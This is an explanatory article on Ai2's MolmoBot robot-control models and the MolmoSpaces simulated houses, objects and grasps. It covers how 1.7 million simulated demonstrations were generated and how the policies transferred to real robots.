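# MolmoBot and MolmoSpaces: Ai2's robot models trained entirely in simulation

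## What Ai2 released and the problem it addresses

MolmoBot is a family of robot-control models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle, released in March 2026. Each model takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the black bowl", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Most models of this kind learn from recordings of people steering real robots. MolmoBot learned from about 1.7 million recordings that a computer program made in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated houses and objects that Ai2 had published a month earlier. *MolmoBØT* (Deshpande, Guru and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests with a real tabletop arm in four settings, the best model had a success rate of 79.2%, against 39.2% for π0.5, a model by the company Physical Intelligence that learned from large amounts of real-robot data.

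Ai2 trained the models for two robots. The Franka FR3 is a single arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Ai2 used it in the DROID setup, an arrangement of arm, gripper and cameras that many laboratories use. Its main task is pick-and-place, which means grasping a named object and putting it in, on or next to another. The RB-Y1, made by Rainbow Robotics, has two arms on a wheeled base, and it also opens doors, drawers and cabinets.

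### How a robot learns from demonstrations

Roboticists call the trained model a policy. It turns camera images, joint positions and an instruction into robot movements many times a second. The leading way to train a policy is to have it imitate demonstrations. A demonstration, or trajectory, records the camera images, joint positions and next movement at each moment of one successful performance of a task. The DROID setup runs at 15 steps a second, so a 17-second demonstration contains about 250 steps.

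For each recorded moment, the policy predicts a movement from everything it receives at that moment. Training adjusts the policy's internal numbers to reduce the average error between the predicted and recorded movements as far as the procedure can. The policy learns from the recordings to open the gripper above the bowl, without anyone writing a rule for it. If every demonstration has a white mug on an oak table under a ceiling lamp, nothing in the training penalises a policy that works only in those conditions.

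Current policies usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in one step rather than one movement at a time. The main MolmoBot model and Physical Intelligence's π0, the predecessor of π0.5, both produce their actions by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action by predicting the direction from one to the other. This is useful because a scene usually allows several good movements. For example, a gripper can approach a mug from the left or the right, but a network that averaged its examples would send the gripper straight into the mug. With flow matching, different noise can lead to different sensible actions.

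A vision-language-action model (VLA) gets its understanding of language from earlier training. Its developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then extend it to output robot actions. π0, π0.5 and the main MolmoBot model are all VLAs. Ai2 built the main MolmoBot model on Molmo2, its own model for images and video.

### What real demonstrations cost

Researchers usually record demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with hand controls while a computer stores the images and movements. Ai2's announcement of the release, *MolmoBot* (2026), gives figures for several such efforts. Thirteen institutions used the same hardware to collect the DROID dataset, which contains 76,000 teleoperated demonstrations, roughly 350 hours, from 564 scenes and 86 tasks. For RT-1, an earlier robot model by Google DeepMind, operators spent 17 months recording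 130,000 demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment pools over a million recordings from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot.

An hour of usable recording takes more than an hour of work, because somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt and operators make mistakes. Deshpande and colleagues assume about three hours of work per usable hour, a ratio they take from ALOHA, another teleoperation system. At that rate DROID would have required about 1,050 hours of operator time, which is less than one person's working year, so operator time can hardly be the main expense. Variety probably costs more, because adding a new kitchen to the data means taking a robot there, setting it up and finding things for it to pick up. Another thousand demonstrations at the same table would be cheap by comparison, but would teach the policy much less.

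Ai2 also objects that much of the real-robot data behind the most capable systems is closed. Deshpande and colleagues write that the industrial laboratories often disclose only part of their data mixtures, filtering decisions and training recipes. Other researchers can adapt some of the finished models but struggle to find out what made them work.

### Why most researchers wanted some real data

Simulation avoids nearly all of this. A program can generate any number of kitchens and reset a table automatically. It also has the exact position of every object, so it can plan a successful movement without a human operator. The main obstacle has been the sim-to-real gap, the differences in appearance and physics that make a policy trained in simulation fail on a real robot. Rendered light behaves differently from real light, and the weight and friction assigned to a simulated mug may not match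 those of a real one. Some simulators don't model contact at all. According to Ai2's *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026), the institute's own earlier simulators counted an object as grasped once it entered a sphere around the gripper. A policy trained this way can learn to bring its gripper near a mug, but not to close two fingers on it.

The standard remedy is domain randomisation. The program varies lighting, textures, cameras and physics from one demonstration to the next, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation to the policy. If this works well enough, the policy can control a real robot without any real-robot data or fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot transfer.

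Deshpande and colleagues say the field mostly doubted that training entirely in simulation could work for manipulation. In their account, the prevailing view was that simulation is good for pretraining or stress-testing, but some real data is then needed to close the gap between simulation and the real world. They have a motive to exaggerate this consensus because they are challenging it, but what the big developers do fits their description. Physical Intelligence trains its π models on teleoperated data, and NVIDIA arranges the data for its GR00T robot models as a pyramid with teleoperated recordings at the top. The few earlier arms trained mainly in simulation had worked under narrower conditions, such as a fixed camera.

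The physics of manipulation was another reason for doubt. Ai2 had shown with an earlier model, SPOC, that a robot could learn to navigate real buildings from simulated houses alone. That success was weak evidence about manipulation, because a robot crossing a room mostly has to avoid touching things. To lift a mug, a robot has to make contact with it, and a small error in friction or finger position can decide whether the mug stays in the grip.

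Ai2 relied on variety in its simulated training. Ranjay Krishna, who directed the institute's PRIOR research team, argued that a policy copes better with reality if the rooms, objects and camera views in that training differ widely, and that photorealistic images matter less. His statement appeared in The AI Economy's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI*.

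"Entirely in simulation" means that the policies never received a demonstration by a real robot, which removes the expense of collecting such demonstrations. But Molmo2 had learned from images and text before any robot training began, and Ai2 tuned the physics of the simulated Franka arm in MolmoSpaces with measurements from a real one, which pushed and picked up cubes of known weight. Deshpande and colleagues write that reliable deployment may still require data from the place where the robot will work, but they hope that simulation will greatly reduce the amount of real recording.

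### What is in the release

MolmoBot is a family of robot models, while MolmoSpaces is a simulated world with a benchmark and cannot run a robot. Some press coverage left the impression that Ai2 had released two models. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* refers to models in its headline, then names "two new open-source systems", MolmoSpaces and MolmoBot. The AI Economy came closer with "two open tools" and a list of the three MolmoBot types, but it presented MolmoSpaces as new in March, when it had been public for a month. Ai2's news page called the whole release a "simulation-first stack", which is about right.

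| Name | What it is | Public in 2026 from |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces | Simulated houses, objects and grasps, with tools for using them | 11 February |
| MolmoSpaces-Bench | Standard tasks for testing policies in those houses | 11 February |
| MolmoBot, MolmoBot-Pi0, MolmoBot-SPOC | Three types of trained policy | 11 March |
| MolmoBot-Engine | The program that generates demonstrations in MolmoSpaces | 24 March |
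| MolmoBot-Data | The 1.7 million simulated demonstrations | 27 March |

Of the three types of policy, MolmoBot is the strongest. MolmoBot-Pi0 copies the architecture of π0, so that comparing it with Physical Intelligence's models tests mainly the training data. MolmoBot-SPOC is a small model for robots with little computing power. MolmoBot itself has variants. MolmoBot-Img receives only the current images, while the flagship, MolmoBot (H=1), also receives those from one earlier moment. On the download page for the tabletop flagship, *MolmoBot-DROID* (2026), Ai2 uses the label F=2 instead of H=1, presumably for two frames.

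For tests inside the simulator, Deshpande and colleagues report oracle success, which counts a trial as successful if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it put a banana in a bowl and then knocked it out again. For pick-and-place, they therefore also report the share of trials in which the goal still held at the final step.

### Dates, versions and licences

Ai2 released the work in stages. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) described the simulated world in February, and Ai2 published the code, the objects and scenes, and the benchmark on 11 February. Ai2 announced MolmoBot on 11 March, and the first version of the MolmoBot paper followed in mid-March. The announcement listed training data and training code as part of the release, but Ai2 made them available only on 27 March, along with new benchmark results. An improved version of the MolmoSpaces software came out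 on 12 June, and *MolmoSpaces* was published in July at Robotics: Science and Systems, a research conference in Sydney.

The claims in the MolmoBot paper became narrower between versions. In the first version, Deshpande and colleagues counted 1.8 million demonstrations and called zero-shot transfer "effective for both static and mobile manipulation". The dataset table in the later version adds up to 1.7 million, which is also Ai2's figure for the published data. In that version's conclusion, they claim state-of-the-art results only for static manipulation, with "demonstrated extension" to mobile tasks and articulated objects such as doors and drawers. They concede that no suitable model exists to compare with theirs on the RB-Y1. The narrower wording suits the evidence better, since a success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The headline figures of 79.2% and 39.2% are the same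 in both versions.

Ai2 has released the model weights, data, generator and training code under several licences. The software in the code repository, Ai2's *MolmoSpaces* (2026), is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The data from Objaverse, a large public collection of 3D objects, are under ODC-BY 1.0, and the other simulation data are under CC BY 4.0. Both data licences require attribution. Ai2 says it intends the material for research and education. Apache 2.0 also covers the weights of the tabletop flagship and of the mobile robot's door-opening model, Ai2's *MolmoBot-RBY1DoorOpening* (2026). Ai2 lists the licence for one of the small models, *MolmoBot-SPOC-RBY1Rigid* (2026), only as "other" and refers to a separate file.

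A company that wanted to build a product on the simulated houses would also have to check the licences of the individual Objaverse objects, which are recorded in the Objaverse metadata. ODC-BY covers Objaverse as a collection, but each object has its own Creative Commons licence, and about 77,000 of the more than 800,000 objects have licences that prohibit commercial use. Ai2 included some 129,000 Objaverse objects in MolmoSpaces. The filters it lists for selecting them include scale, texture quality and file size, but not licence.

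### Departures from Ai2

On 12 March, the day after the MolmoBot announcement, Ai2 told its staff that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to research AI at the largest scale, where a nonprofit struggles to pay for computing. Microsoft hired Farhadi and Krishna later that month, GeekWire reported. Krishna had led the MolmoBot project and was a senior adviser on the paper, along with Dhruv Shah of Princeton University. People familiar with Ai2's finances told GeekWire that its main funder was expected to favour practical applications over open foundation models in future. Ai2 continued to release robot models, publishing *MolmoAct 2* (2026) on 5 May and its full code and training data on 28 May.

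## MolmoSpaces: the simulated houses, objects and grasps

All of MolmoBot's demonstrations took place in MolmoSpaces, which contains about 232,000 indoor scenes, 130,000 objects and 42 million ways of gripping those objects. Ai2 had published simulated rooms since 2017, mainly for navigation research, and could also draw on hundreds of thousands of 3D models from Objaverse. A robot in the older rooms could pick up a mug without touching it, so the mug's weight and any slight overlap with the table hardly mattered. For MolmoSpaces, Ai2 had to convert the rooms and models so that a simulated gripper could push, lift and drop things realistically.

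### The scenes

Kim and colleagues divide the scenes into five collections. "THOR objects" in the table are the furniture and household items that Ai2's artists made for its earlier simulators.

| Collection | Ai2's name | Scenes | How Ai2 made it | Objects per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | MSTwin | 1 | Manual copy of a real kitchen | 8 |
| Hand-built rooms | MSCrafted | 120 | 3D artists | about 30 |
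| THOR houses | MSProc | 12,000 | Placement rules, THOR objects only | about 72 |
| Objaverse houses | MSProcObja | 110,000 | Placement rules, THOR and Objaverse objects | about 105 |
| Language-model scenes | MSMultiType | 110,000 | Language model and search program | about 150 |

The digital twin reproduces Ai2's own kitchen, so that researchers can compare a robot's behaviour in simulation and reality under closely matched conditions.

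The hand-built rooms come from AI2-THOR, Ai2's 2017 simulator. Artists modelled 30 kitchens, 30 living rooms, 30 bedrooms and 30 bathrooms from reference photographs. *AI2-THOR* (2017) presents manual design as an advantage, arguing that automatically generated scenes are biased. But artists work slowly, and 120 rooms are too few for a policy that should work in any kitchen.

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) replaced the artists with a program that assembles whole houses by rule. The researchers generated 10,000 houses and trained a simple network on camera images from them. The network achieved the best results of the time on six benchmarks for navigation, rearranging objects and arm manipulation. The THOR houses in MolmoSpaces have one to ten rooms, and Ai2 set aside 2,000 of the 12,000 for validation and testing. Ai2's software documentation page *Assets and resource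 manager* lists about 120,000 houses in this collection. That is almost certainly a mistake, because it would raise the total to about 340,000 scenes.

To add Objaverse objects to such houses without writing placement rules for thousands of new kinds of object, Ai2 matched each kind to the most similar THOR category. It compared the rooms where the two occur, their positions on floors or walls, their sizes and their meanings. When the program places something from a THOR category, it can choose any Objaverse object matched to that category. The houses are still less varied than you might expect from their number, because about 72 of the 105 objects in an average house come from the THOR library, which has only some 1,600 models.

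The language-model scenes build on *Holodeck* (2023), which introduced a system for generating 3D scenes from written descriptions. Given a description such as "a primary school classroom", a language model proposes objects and constraints on their placement. A search program then looks for positions that meet the constraints. Ai2 produced the descriptions automatically from 546 types of room and 101 types of place, including dental clinics and bowling alleys. Just under a fifth of the scenes are residential, and healthcare, schools and offices each account for about an eighth.

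In 90% of the descriptions, Ai2 also specified an imaginary person whose taste the place should suit. For example, a waiting room for a collector of vinyl records contains different objects from an ordinary one. The language model's original instructions in Holodeck were to put most objects along the walls, which works in a living room but not in a classroom. Ai2 removed the emphasis on walls and added a grid option that lets the search program arrange desks in rows.

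### Selecting the objects

Objaverse consists of 3D models that about 100,000 artists uploaded to Sketchfab, a website for sharing such work. According to *Objaverse*, Sketchfab sorts the models into only 18 categories. The artists also add their own tags, but *Leveraging VLM-Based Pipelines to Annotate 3D Objects* (2023) calls these "inconsistent and unreliable". A file tagged as a plate may contain a plate with a fork on it, or a plate stuck to a piece of table.

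Ai2 began with 625,000 of the models. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o pictures of each one from several sides and asked for a description, the object's type, size, mass and normal upright position, and whether a hand could pick it up. Some answers were malformed or unreliable, so Ai2 ran another round with GPT-4.1, which counted the objects in each file, checked for missing or extra parts, and scored the surface texture from 0 to 9.

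Ai2 used these answers to drop models that had incomplete records, contained more than one object or had an estimated size far outside the normal range. The remaining models had to score at least 4 for texture, compress to less than 1.5 megabytes and look similar in different renderers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also had to give the same answer on whether the object could hold other things, as a table can. If it could, its collision shape had to be watertight and cover at least 80% of its horizontal surface. Finally, Ai2 removed any object that was the only one of its kind.

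About 129,000 objects of almost 2,800 kinds remained, roughly one in five. That is more than twice as many objects as Holodeck had. The mix reflects what artists upload more than what people keep at home. Toys and games make up 16.1% and weapons and armour 7.4%, while kitchenware, tableware, kitchen utensils and drinking vessels together make up about 3.4%. For the Objaverse houses, Ai2 excluded weapons and anything without a plausible place in a home, which left 92,500 objects of about 2,000 kinds.

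### Mass, friction and collision shapes

Most of these objects exist only as files and cannot be weighed, so Ai2 compared the mass and density of each rigid object in the simulator with a language model's estimate, and adjusted the density where the two differed. Ai2's documentation page *Asset and Grasp Libraries* gives the example of a red wooden block that is 5 centimetres wide and has a mass of 62 grams, which is about right for wood. A language model probably estimates the mass of such objects well, but it cannot tell from a picture whether a bottle is full.

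Ai2 chose the other physical settings by adjusting the simulation until the simulated movements matched its measurements of the real Franka arm, then applied the resulting values to all objects. The example record has fields for mass and size but none for friction, so a rubber ball and a glass bottle probably have the same friction in the simulator.

Doors and drawers required more manual work. Ai2's staff annotated 22 categories of THOR furniture and appliances with the type of joint (hinge or slide) and its axis, position and range of movement. They then steered a simulated Franka arm by hand to open and close these objects, and tuned the joints and the weight of the moving parts until the objects behaved plausibly.

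A physics engine usually calculates contact with a simplified collision shape, because using the detailed visible surface would make the calculation slow and unstable. For most objects that a robot can pick up, Ai2 used a program called CoACD to divide the surface into convex pieces (pieces without hollows). A mug needs several pieces because a single convex shape would close its opening, and a robot could never drop anything into it. Tables and dressers mostly have simple collision shapes such as boxes, which avoid the problems caused by contact between two complicated surfaces. Ai2 also used simple shapes for very small or thin objects to keep the simulation stable.

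### Four physics checks

A well-made object can still be unusable if it is badly placed. For example, a cup that overlaps with a shelf may shoot out when the simulation starts. Ai2 therefore ran every scene for about 20 simulated seconds, saved the positions where the objects settled, and did four tests.

In the stability test, Ai2 let the simulation continue and removed objects that kept jittering. In the intersection test, it checked for overlapping objects, removing the loose one if the other was fixed and the smaller one if both were loose. In the lift test, it applied an upward force to every loose object and removed those that rose less than 5 centimetres and were stuck inside something else. In the articulation test, it applied force to the joints of doors, drawers and similar parts. If a part moved through less than 70% of its range, Ai2 removed any loose objects in its way. Ai2's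 announcement gives lower thresholds for the lift and articulation tests, 2 centimetres and 60%.

Kim and colleagues report these pass rates, in per cent, for the simulator MuJoCo:

| Collection | Stability | Intersection | Lift | Articulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built rooms | 100.0 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| THOR houses | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 97.4 |
| Objaverse houses | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 93.7 |
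| Language-model scenes | 94.9 | 93.7 | 99.6 | 65.2 |

MolmoSpaces reports that more than 95% of the scenes passed. When the rates are weighted by collection size, this is true of stability, intersection and lifting, but the articulation rate is only about 80%, because almost half of all scenes are language-model scenes, which have a lower rate. The 95% figure may come from an unweighted average of the sixteen rates, which is 95.9%.

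Kim and colleagues attribute the weak result to the layout. The search program placed large furniture so that a robot could get from door to door, and small objects so that it could reach them. When they inspected failed scenes by hand, they found that most of the problems came from the shapes and positions of objects, not from the physics. A plausible example is a cabinet too close to other furniture for its door to open, which removing loose objects would not fix.

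The language-model scenes also have more moving furniture than the Objaverse houses, about 12 pieces each compared with 7, but that can explain only a little of the gap. If one stuck piece is enough to fail a scene, about 89% of scenes with 12 pieces would still pass at the Objaverse houses' failure rate per piece. The language-model scenes may therefore be a poor place to practise opening things, though they do almost as well as the others, or better, when a robot only has to lift an object.

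Kim and colleagues repeated the stability test in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's simulator. They report testing 1,000 scenes from each collection, although there are only 120 hand-built rooms. Pass rates ranged from 92.5% to 95.9% across the collections. The hand-built rooms had the lowest rate, even though they had all passed in MuJoCo, so a scene that is stable in one simulator can need further work in another.

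### How Ai2 found the grasps

A program that makes demonstrations needs places to grip each object, which MolmoSpaces supplies in advance as a list of grasps. Each grasp is a position and orientation of the gripper relative to the object, so it remains valid wherever the object stands.

To find grasps for a mug, the program starts with the mug's collision shape and a model of the Robotiq 2F-85, the two-fingered gripper of the DROID setup. It picks pairs of points on opposite surfaces where the fingers would press towards each other, such as the inside and outside of the rim or the two sides of the handle. It then clusters the candidate grasps by position and orientation and tests some from every cluster, because otherwise hundreds of nearly identical grasps on the rim could fill the list.

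In each test, the simulated gripper closes on the mug, then shifts and twists. If the mug slips out, the program discards the grasp. It keeps up to 1,000 successful grasps for each object.

For a drawer, the program samples points only on the handle or another part meant for opening it, and discards any grasp in which the gripper would hit the rest of the furniture. The grasp also has to move the drawer through at least 70% of its range in both directions without losing contact, a test that replaces the shake test.

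Ai2 did this for 48,111 objects and obtained more than 42 million grasps, an average of about 870 per object. GraspGen, a 2025 dataset, has more grasps (53.1 million) but covers only 8,515 objects. For a policy that has to pick up unfamiliar objects, a wider range of objects is probably more useful than a few hundred more grasps for each one.

Many of the grasps failed when Ai2 first tried them in furnished scenes. The program had tested each object alone and without gravity. In those tests, a gripper could reach a mug from below, but on a table the tabletop is in the way. A grip on the edge of a pan may also slip once the pan has weight.

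Ai2 responded by favouring grasps in which the object touches the middle of the finger pads, where the hold is more stable. This made the grasps worse for pens, forks and credit cards, because the fingers are too wide to reach around such flat objects with the middle of the pad. Ai2 therefore favoured contact near the fingertips for thin objects. It also introduced the clustering, whereas previously the program had kept the first 1,000 grasps that passed.

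Ai2 tested the grasps by placing a gripper without an arm in the scenes. It discarded grasps that caused a collision 4 centimetres before the final position, on the way to it or at it, and had the gripper carry out the rest. Some of these still failed because shelves and refrigerators left too little room to lift things, long objects rotated between the fingers, or pieces of furniture rose off the floor instead of opening. Kim and colleagues calculate success rates only for grasps that passed the collision checks, so the rates don't measure how often the surroundings rule out a grasp. A gripper without an arm can also reach places that a real Franka cannot, so the program that makes demonstrations has to check for that separately.

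### Simulators and renderers

Researchers can load the scenes and objects into MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and ManiSkill. The original files are in MuJoCo's format, and Ai2 provides converted copies for Isaac Sim. In March 2026 Ai2 still described its ManiSkill loader as experimental (*MolmoSpaces-ManiSkill*, 2026). The code repository by Kim and colleagues supports generating demonstrations and running MolmoSpaces-Bench only in MuJoCo. A laboratory that prefers Isaac Sim can use the houses but has to write its own program to generate demonstrations.

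MuJoCo calculates how objects move and touch, and a renderer turns the result into the camera images that a policy receives. Anyone who installs MolmoSpaces has to choose between two renderers, and the choice affects only the images. The classic renderer comes with MuJoCo and uses an old, fixed set of graphics functions. The MuJoCo documentation describes it as efficient but without all the features of the best rendering engines. The other renderer is Filament, which Google built for real-time graphics on phones and computers. Filament uses physical models of how materials reflect light, so a steel pan and a plastic bowl look different under the same lamp. It can also light a scene with an image of the surroundings.

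## How the 1.7 million simulated demonstrations were made

The program MolmoBot-Engine turns the houses, objects and grasps of MolmoSpaces into demonstrations. For each demonstration, it prepares a scene for one task, varies the scene's appearance and physics, and steers the simulated robot with a script. The script uses the exact object positions in the simulator, not camera images, which the program records only for the policy to learn from. These images came from MuJoCo's classic renderer rather than Filament, in keeping with Ai2's emphasis on variety over photorealism.

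### Preparing a scene

Suppose the Franka arm has to put a mug in a bowl. The program picks a finished house and, without changing its layout or furniture, adds a mug and a bowl from the object library, and sometimes other objects as distractors. A receptacle such as the bowl can be up to 50 centimetres long, 50 centimetres wide and 15 centimetres high. The diagonal of the mug's footprint must be shorter than the bowl's. The program also uses the object descriptions in MolmoSpaces to check that the receptacle is a sensible place to put something.

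It places the objects within the robot's reach, without overlaps, and rotates them at random relative to the robot. The mug's handle points towards the arm in some demonstrations and away from it in others, so the script has to approach the mug from different sides.

The program then varies the number of lights and their positions, brightness, colours and shadows. It gives objects and some of the existing furniture new surfaces, using computer-generated patterns or AI2-THOR's image files. It also changes friction, mass and joint damping. Deshpande and colleagues describe the ranges for these physical properties only as "plausible" and give no numbers for the lights or surfaces.

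A test script on the *env* page of Ai2's software documentation varies friction, mass and inertia with a ratio of 0.2, which presumably means up to 20% either way. It also changes colours by 0.2, twice the default setting. Ai2 may have used other values for the dataset. Similar values would cover a modest error in the estimated mass of a mug, but not the difference in friction between rubber and glass.

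### Starting pose and cameras

The arm starts each episode in a slightly different pose. The program turns the joint nearest the base by up to 0.025 radians (1.4 degrees) either way, and the limit increases with each joint to 0.175 radians (10 degrees) at the last one. The base joint has the smallest limit because turning it swings the whole arm. If the hand is 70 centimetres away, a 1.4-degree turn at the base moves it almost 2 centimetres. Ai2 chose the limits to keep the hand within 10 centimetres of its usual starting point.

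The RB-Y1's arms have nearly the same ranges. Its head also turns and tilts by up to 11.4 degrees either way before the episode starts, then stays still.

The cameras vary much more. The simulated Franka has five, and three of them can stand almost anywhere around the work area:

| Camera | Position | Direction | Field of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, wrist | ±1.5 cm sideways, ±0.5 cm vertically, ±2 cm in depth | ±8° roll, ±4° pitch and yaw | 52° ± 4° |
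| Franka, shoulder | ±5 cm | ±8° | 71° |
| Franka, two free cameras | Any side, 20–80 cm away, 5–60 cm above the work area | Towards the centre, ±10 cm | 64–72° |
| Franka, free wide-angle camera | Any side, 20–50 cm away, 5–60 cm above the work area | Towards the centre, ±10 cm | 137–140° |
| RB-Y1, head | ±1 cm | ±4° | 139° ± 3° |
| RB-Y1, both wrists | ±1.5 cm sideways, ±0.5 cm vertically, ±1 cm in depth | ±8° roll, ±4° pitch and yaw | 58° ± 4° |

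If the gripper or the task objects are not visible from a free camera, the program tries another position for the camera, up to 20 times. Without this check, the script could reach for a mug that does not appear in the images, and a policy that imitated it would learn to guess where objects are. The program also records depth images, which Ai2 did not use in training.

### Choosing a grasp

The program takes the mug's list of grasps from MolmoSpaces and adjusts them to the mug's actual position. It adds a copy of each grasp with the gripper rotated 180 degrees, which works equally well because the two fingers are interchangeable.

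The program then ranks the grasps by a weighted score. A grasp ranks higher if it is close to the hand's current position and orientation, close to vertical, and near the mug's centre of mass. The program places phantom copies of the gripper at the best-ranked grasps, up to 128 at a time, and discards any grasp where the copy collides with something. For the remaining grasps, it uses inverse kinematics to calculate whether any combination of joint angles would bring the hand there. It then uses the highest-ranked grasp that the arm can reach.

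Always taking the best-ranked grasp makes the demonstrations more consistent than a random choice would. This probably helps the policy, because similar situations are then paired with similar movements. However, the demonstrations include few awkward grasps, except where clutter rules out the easy ones.

### Carrying out the task

The script for pick-and-place has seven phases, and the program plans the movement separately for each:

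1. Pre-grasp: move the open gripper to a point a short distance from the mug, in line with the grasp.
2. Grasp: move in and close the fingers.
3. Lift: raise the mug.
4. Pre-place: carry it to a point above the bowl.
5. Place: lower it and open the fingers.
6. Post-place: move the hand away.
7. Stow: return to the starting pose.

For the Franka, the script interpolates between these positions and uses inverse kinematics to find the joint angles. Closing the gripper takes half a second and opening it a quarter of a second. The arm then waits a tenth of a second so that it doesn't pull away before the fingers have a firm hold.

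The attempt succeeds if the bowl supports at least half of the mug's weight, has moved no more than 10 centimetres and has turned no more than 45 degrees. When the task is to place one object next to another, the gap between them can be up to 25 centimetres, and the second object must stay within 15 centimetres of where it started.

Sometimes the gripper misses the mug or drops it. The script detects such mistakes and goes back to the first phase. If this happens more than three times, it discards the episode. Successful recordings with a retry stay in the dataset, so the policy also trains on examples of a robot missing a mug, backing off and trying again. A policy trained only on flawless demonstrations might carry an empty gripper to the bowl.

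### Deliberate errors

The program adds random errors to the commanded movements, so the arm does not follow the script exactly even in a successful attempt. The later steps then show how to continue from a slightly wrong position. A policy that has only seen perfect movements has no such examples and can fail after a small error.

The size of the error depends on the size of the movement. The program draws it from a bell curve with this spread:

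spread = 0.1 × commanded movement of the hand

The script then limits the error to 2 centimetres. For a commanded movement of 5 centimetres, the spread is 5 millimetres, so about two-thirds of the errors along each axis are smaller than that. The limit is four times this spread and almost never matters. It has a noticeable effect only on commands of 10 centimetres or more. The script adds no error when the commanded movement is zero, and its errors are smallest during slow, fine movements, where a slip of half a centimetre could knock the mug over.

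Deshpande and colleagues give a similar rule for rotation, with a spread one-tenth that of position and a limit of 5.7 degrees. If the units are metres and radians, a 5-centimetre movement would produce a typical rotation error of only 0.03 degrees, so the errors would shift the hand but hardly tilt it. For the RB-Y1's wheeled base, the program again uses a spread of one-tenth of the movement, with limits of 2 centimetres and 2.8 degrees.

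### Naming the right object

Each demonstration also needs an instruction. "Put the mug in the bowl" is clear if there is one mug on the table, but ambiguous if there are two. A person would then add a detail such as the colour or material, and the program does something similar with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well text matches an image.

An object's candidate names are its category, dictionary terms, and descriptions of one to five words written by a language model. For each name, the program compares the object's CLIP score with the scores of the other objects on the same surface. It drops the name if the object scores below 0.1 or less than 0.03 above any of the others. The program ignores a second mug on another surface in the kitchen, because the robot is supposed to work out from its position which surface the instruction refers to.

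The program then draws from the remaining names at random, with clearer names more likely to be chosen. The probability of a name is proportional to e^(m/0.02), where m is its margin. If "the ceramic mug" has a margin of 0.07 and "the mug" has a margin of 0.05, "the ceramic mug" is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

The dataset stores several valid names for each object. Each time a recording was used in training, Ai2 picked one of these names at random, favouring short ones, and inserted it into one of many sentence patterns. The same recording can therefore appear with "put the mug in the bowl" or a differently worded request. In another task, two receptacles differ only in colour, so the policy can't succeed reliably if it ignores a colour word such as "red".

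### Opening doors and drawers

For the RB-Y1, the scripts for opening things have four phases: pre-grasp, grasp, articulate and post-articulate. The first two work much as they do for a mug, except that the robot grasps a handle. In the third, the hand has to follow the path that the hinge or slide allows, so the script calculates a series of points along an arc around the hinge for a door, or along a straight line for a drawer.

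A door counts as open at 67% of its range. For a door that turns 90 degrees and has its handle 75 centimetres from the hinge, the robot's hand has to travel about 80 centimetres along an arc while turning 60 degrees. An arm on a fixed base would struggle to do this, so the RB-Y1 has to drive and move its arm at the same time. Drawers, cabinets and ovens are easier because the script only has to open them to 15% of their range, which would be 6 centimetres for a drawer with 40 centimetres of travel.

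Ai2 planned these movements with cuRobo, a motion-planning program that runs on graphics processors. It treats the robot as one chain of 23 joints, with three for the base, six for the torso and seven for each arm. Given a target for the hand, cuRobo starts from 64 guesses to find suitable joint positions, then calculates paths that avoid collisions and smooths the result. It represents the robot's body as spheres to keep the calculation manageable. MolmoBot-Engine runs cuRobo for several possible hand positions at once and takes the path with the least total joint movement. If the robot takes too long to reach a point, the program plans again from the current position, up to five times per phase.

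The robot's instruction is to push or pull the door, depending on which side it starts from. According to *data_generation*, another page of Ai2's software documentation, the robot works in the ProcTHOR houses and has up to 40 seconds (400 steps of a tenth of a second) to open the door. The program keeps only the successful attempts.

### What the dataset contains

The result, MolmoBot-Data, has 1.7 million demonstrations with a total length of 5,704 hours, recorded in about 94,200 houses. The breakdown below comes from the first version of the paper, which listed about 2% more hours:

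| Task | Robot | Episodes | Average length | Hours | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | Franka | 781,800 | 4.8 s | 1,042 | 73,200 |
| Pick-and-place | Franka | 554,200 | 17.1 s | 2,638 | 61,600 |
| Place next to an object | Franka | 182,700 | 20.1 s | 1,022 | 44,900 |
| Place by colour | Franka | 28,600 | 17.4 s | 138 | 5,300 |
| Open a door | RB-Y1 | 99,300 | 19.6 s | 542 | 16,700 |
| Pick | RB-Y1 | 62,700 | 10.6 s | 185 | 28,100 |
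| Open a drawer, cabinet or appliance | RB-Y1 | 46,600 | 14.8 s | 192 | 10,500 |
| Pick-and-place | RB-Y1 | 14,800 | 14.0 s | 58 | 9,300 |

The RB-Y1 accounts for only about 12% of the episodes, though a somewhat larger share of the hours. It has fewer than 3% as many pick-and-place demonstrations as the Franka, although it has far more joints to coordinate. Its demonstrations are also less varied, with drawers, cabinets and appliances that come from 217 models, while the Franka picks up 10,700 different objects.

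*MolmoB0T*, the project's website by Deshpande, Guru and colleagues, lists eight task types and more than 9,000 receptacles. The eight types include pick and pick-and-place twice, once for each robot, so there are six different tasks. Most of the 9,000 "receptacles" are objects that the robot has to put something next to. The Franka's ordinary pick-and-place demonstrations use 494 bowls, plates, boxes and other receptacles, which is still far more than any laboratory is likely to have.

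Deshpande and colleagues compare MolmoBot-Data with several other datasets, including two recent simulated ones, InternData-A1 and RoboCasa365:

| Dataset | Source | Episodes | Hours | Environments | Tasks | Types of robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Real | 76,000 | 350 | 564 | 86 | 1 |
| Open X-Embodiment | Real | over 1 million | not listed | not listed | 527 | 22 |
| InternData-A1 | Simulated | 630,000 | 7,433 | 227 | 70 | 4 |
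| RoboCasa365 | Simulated | 500,000 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 365 | 1 |
| MolmoBot-Data | Simulated | 1.7 million | 5,704 | 94,200 | 8 | 2 |

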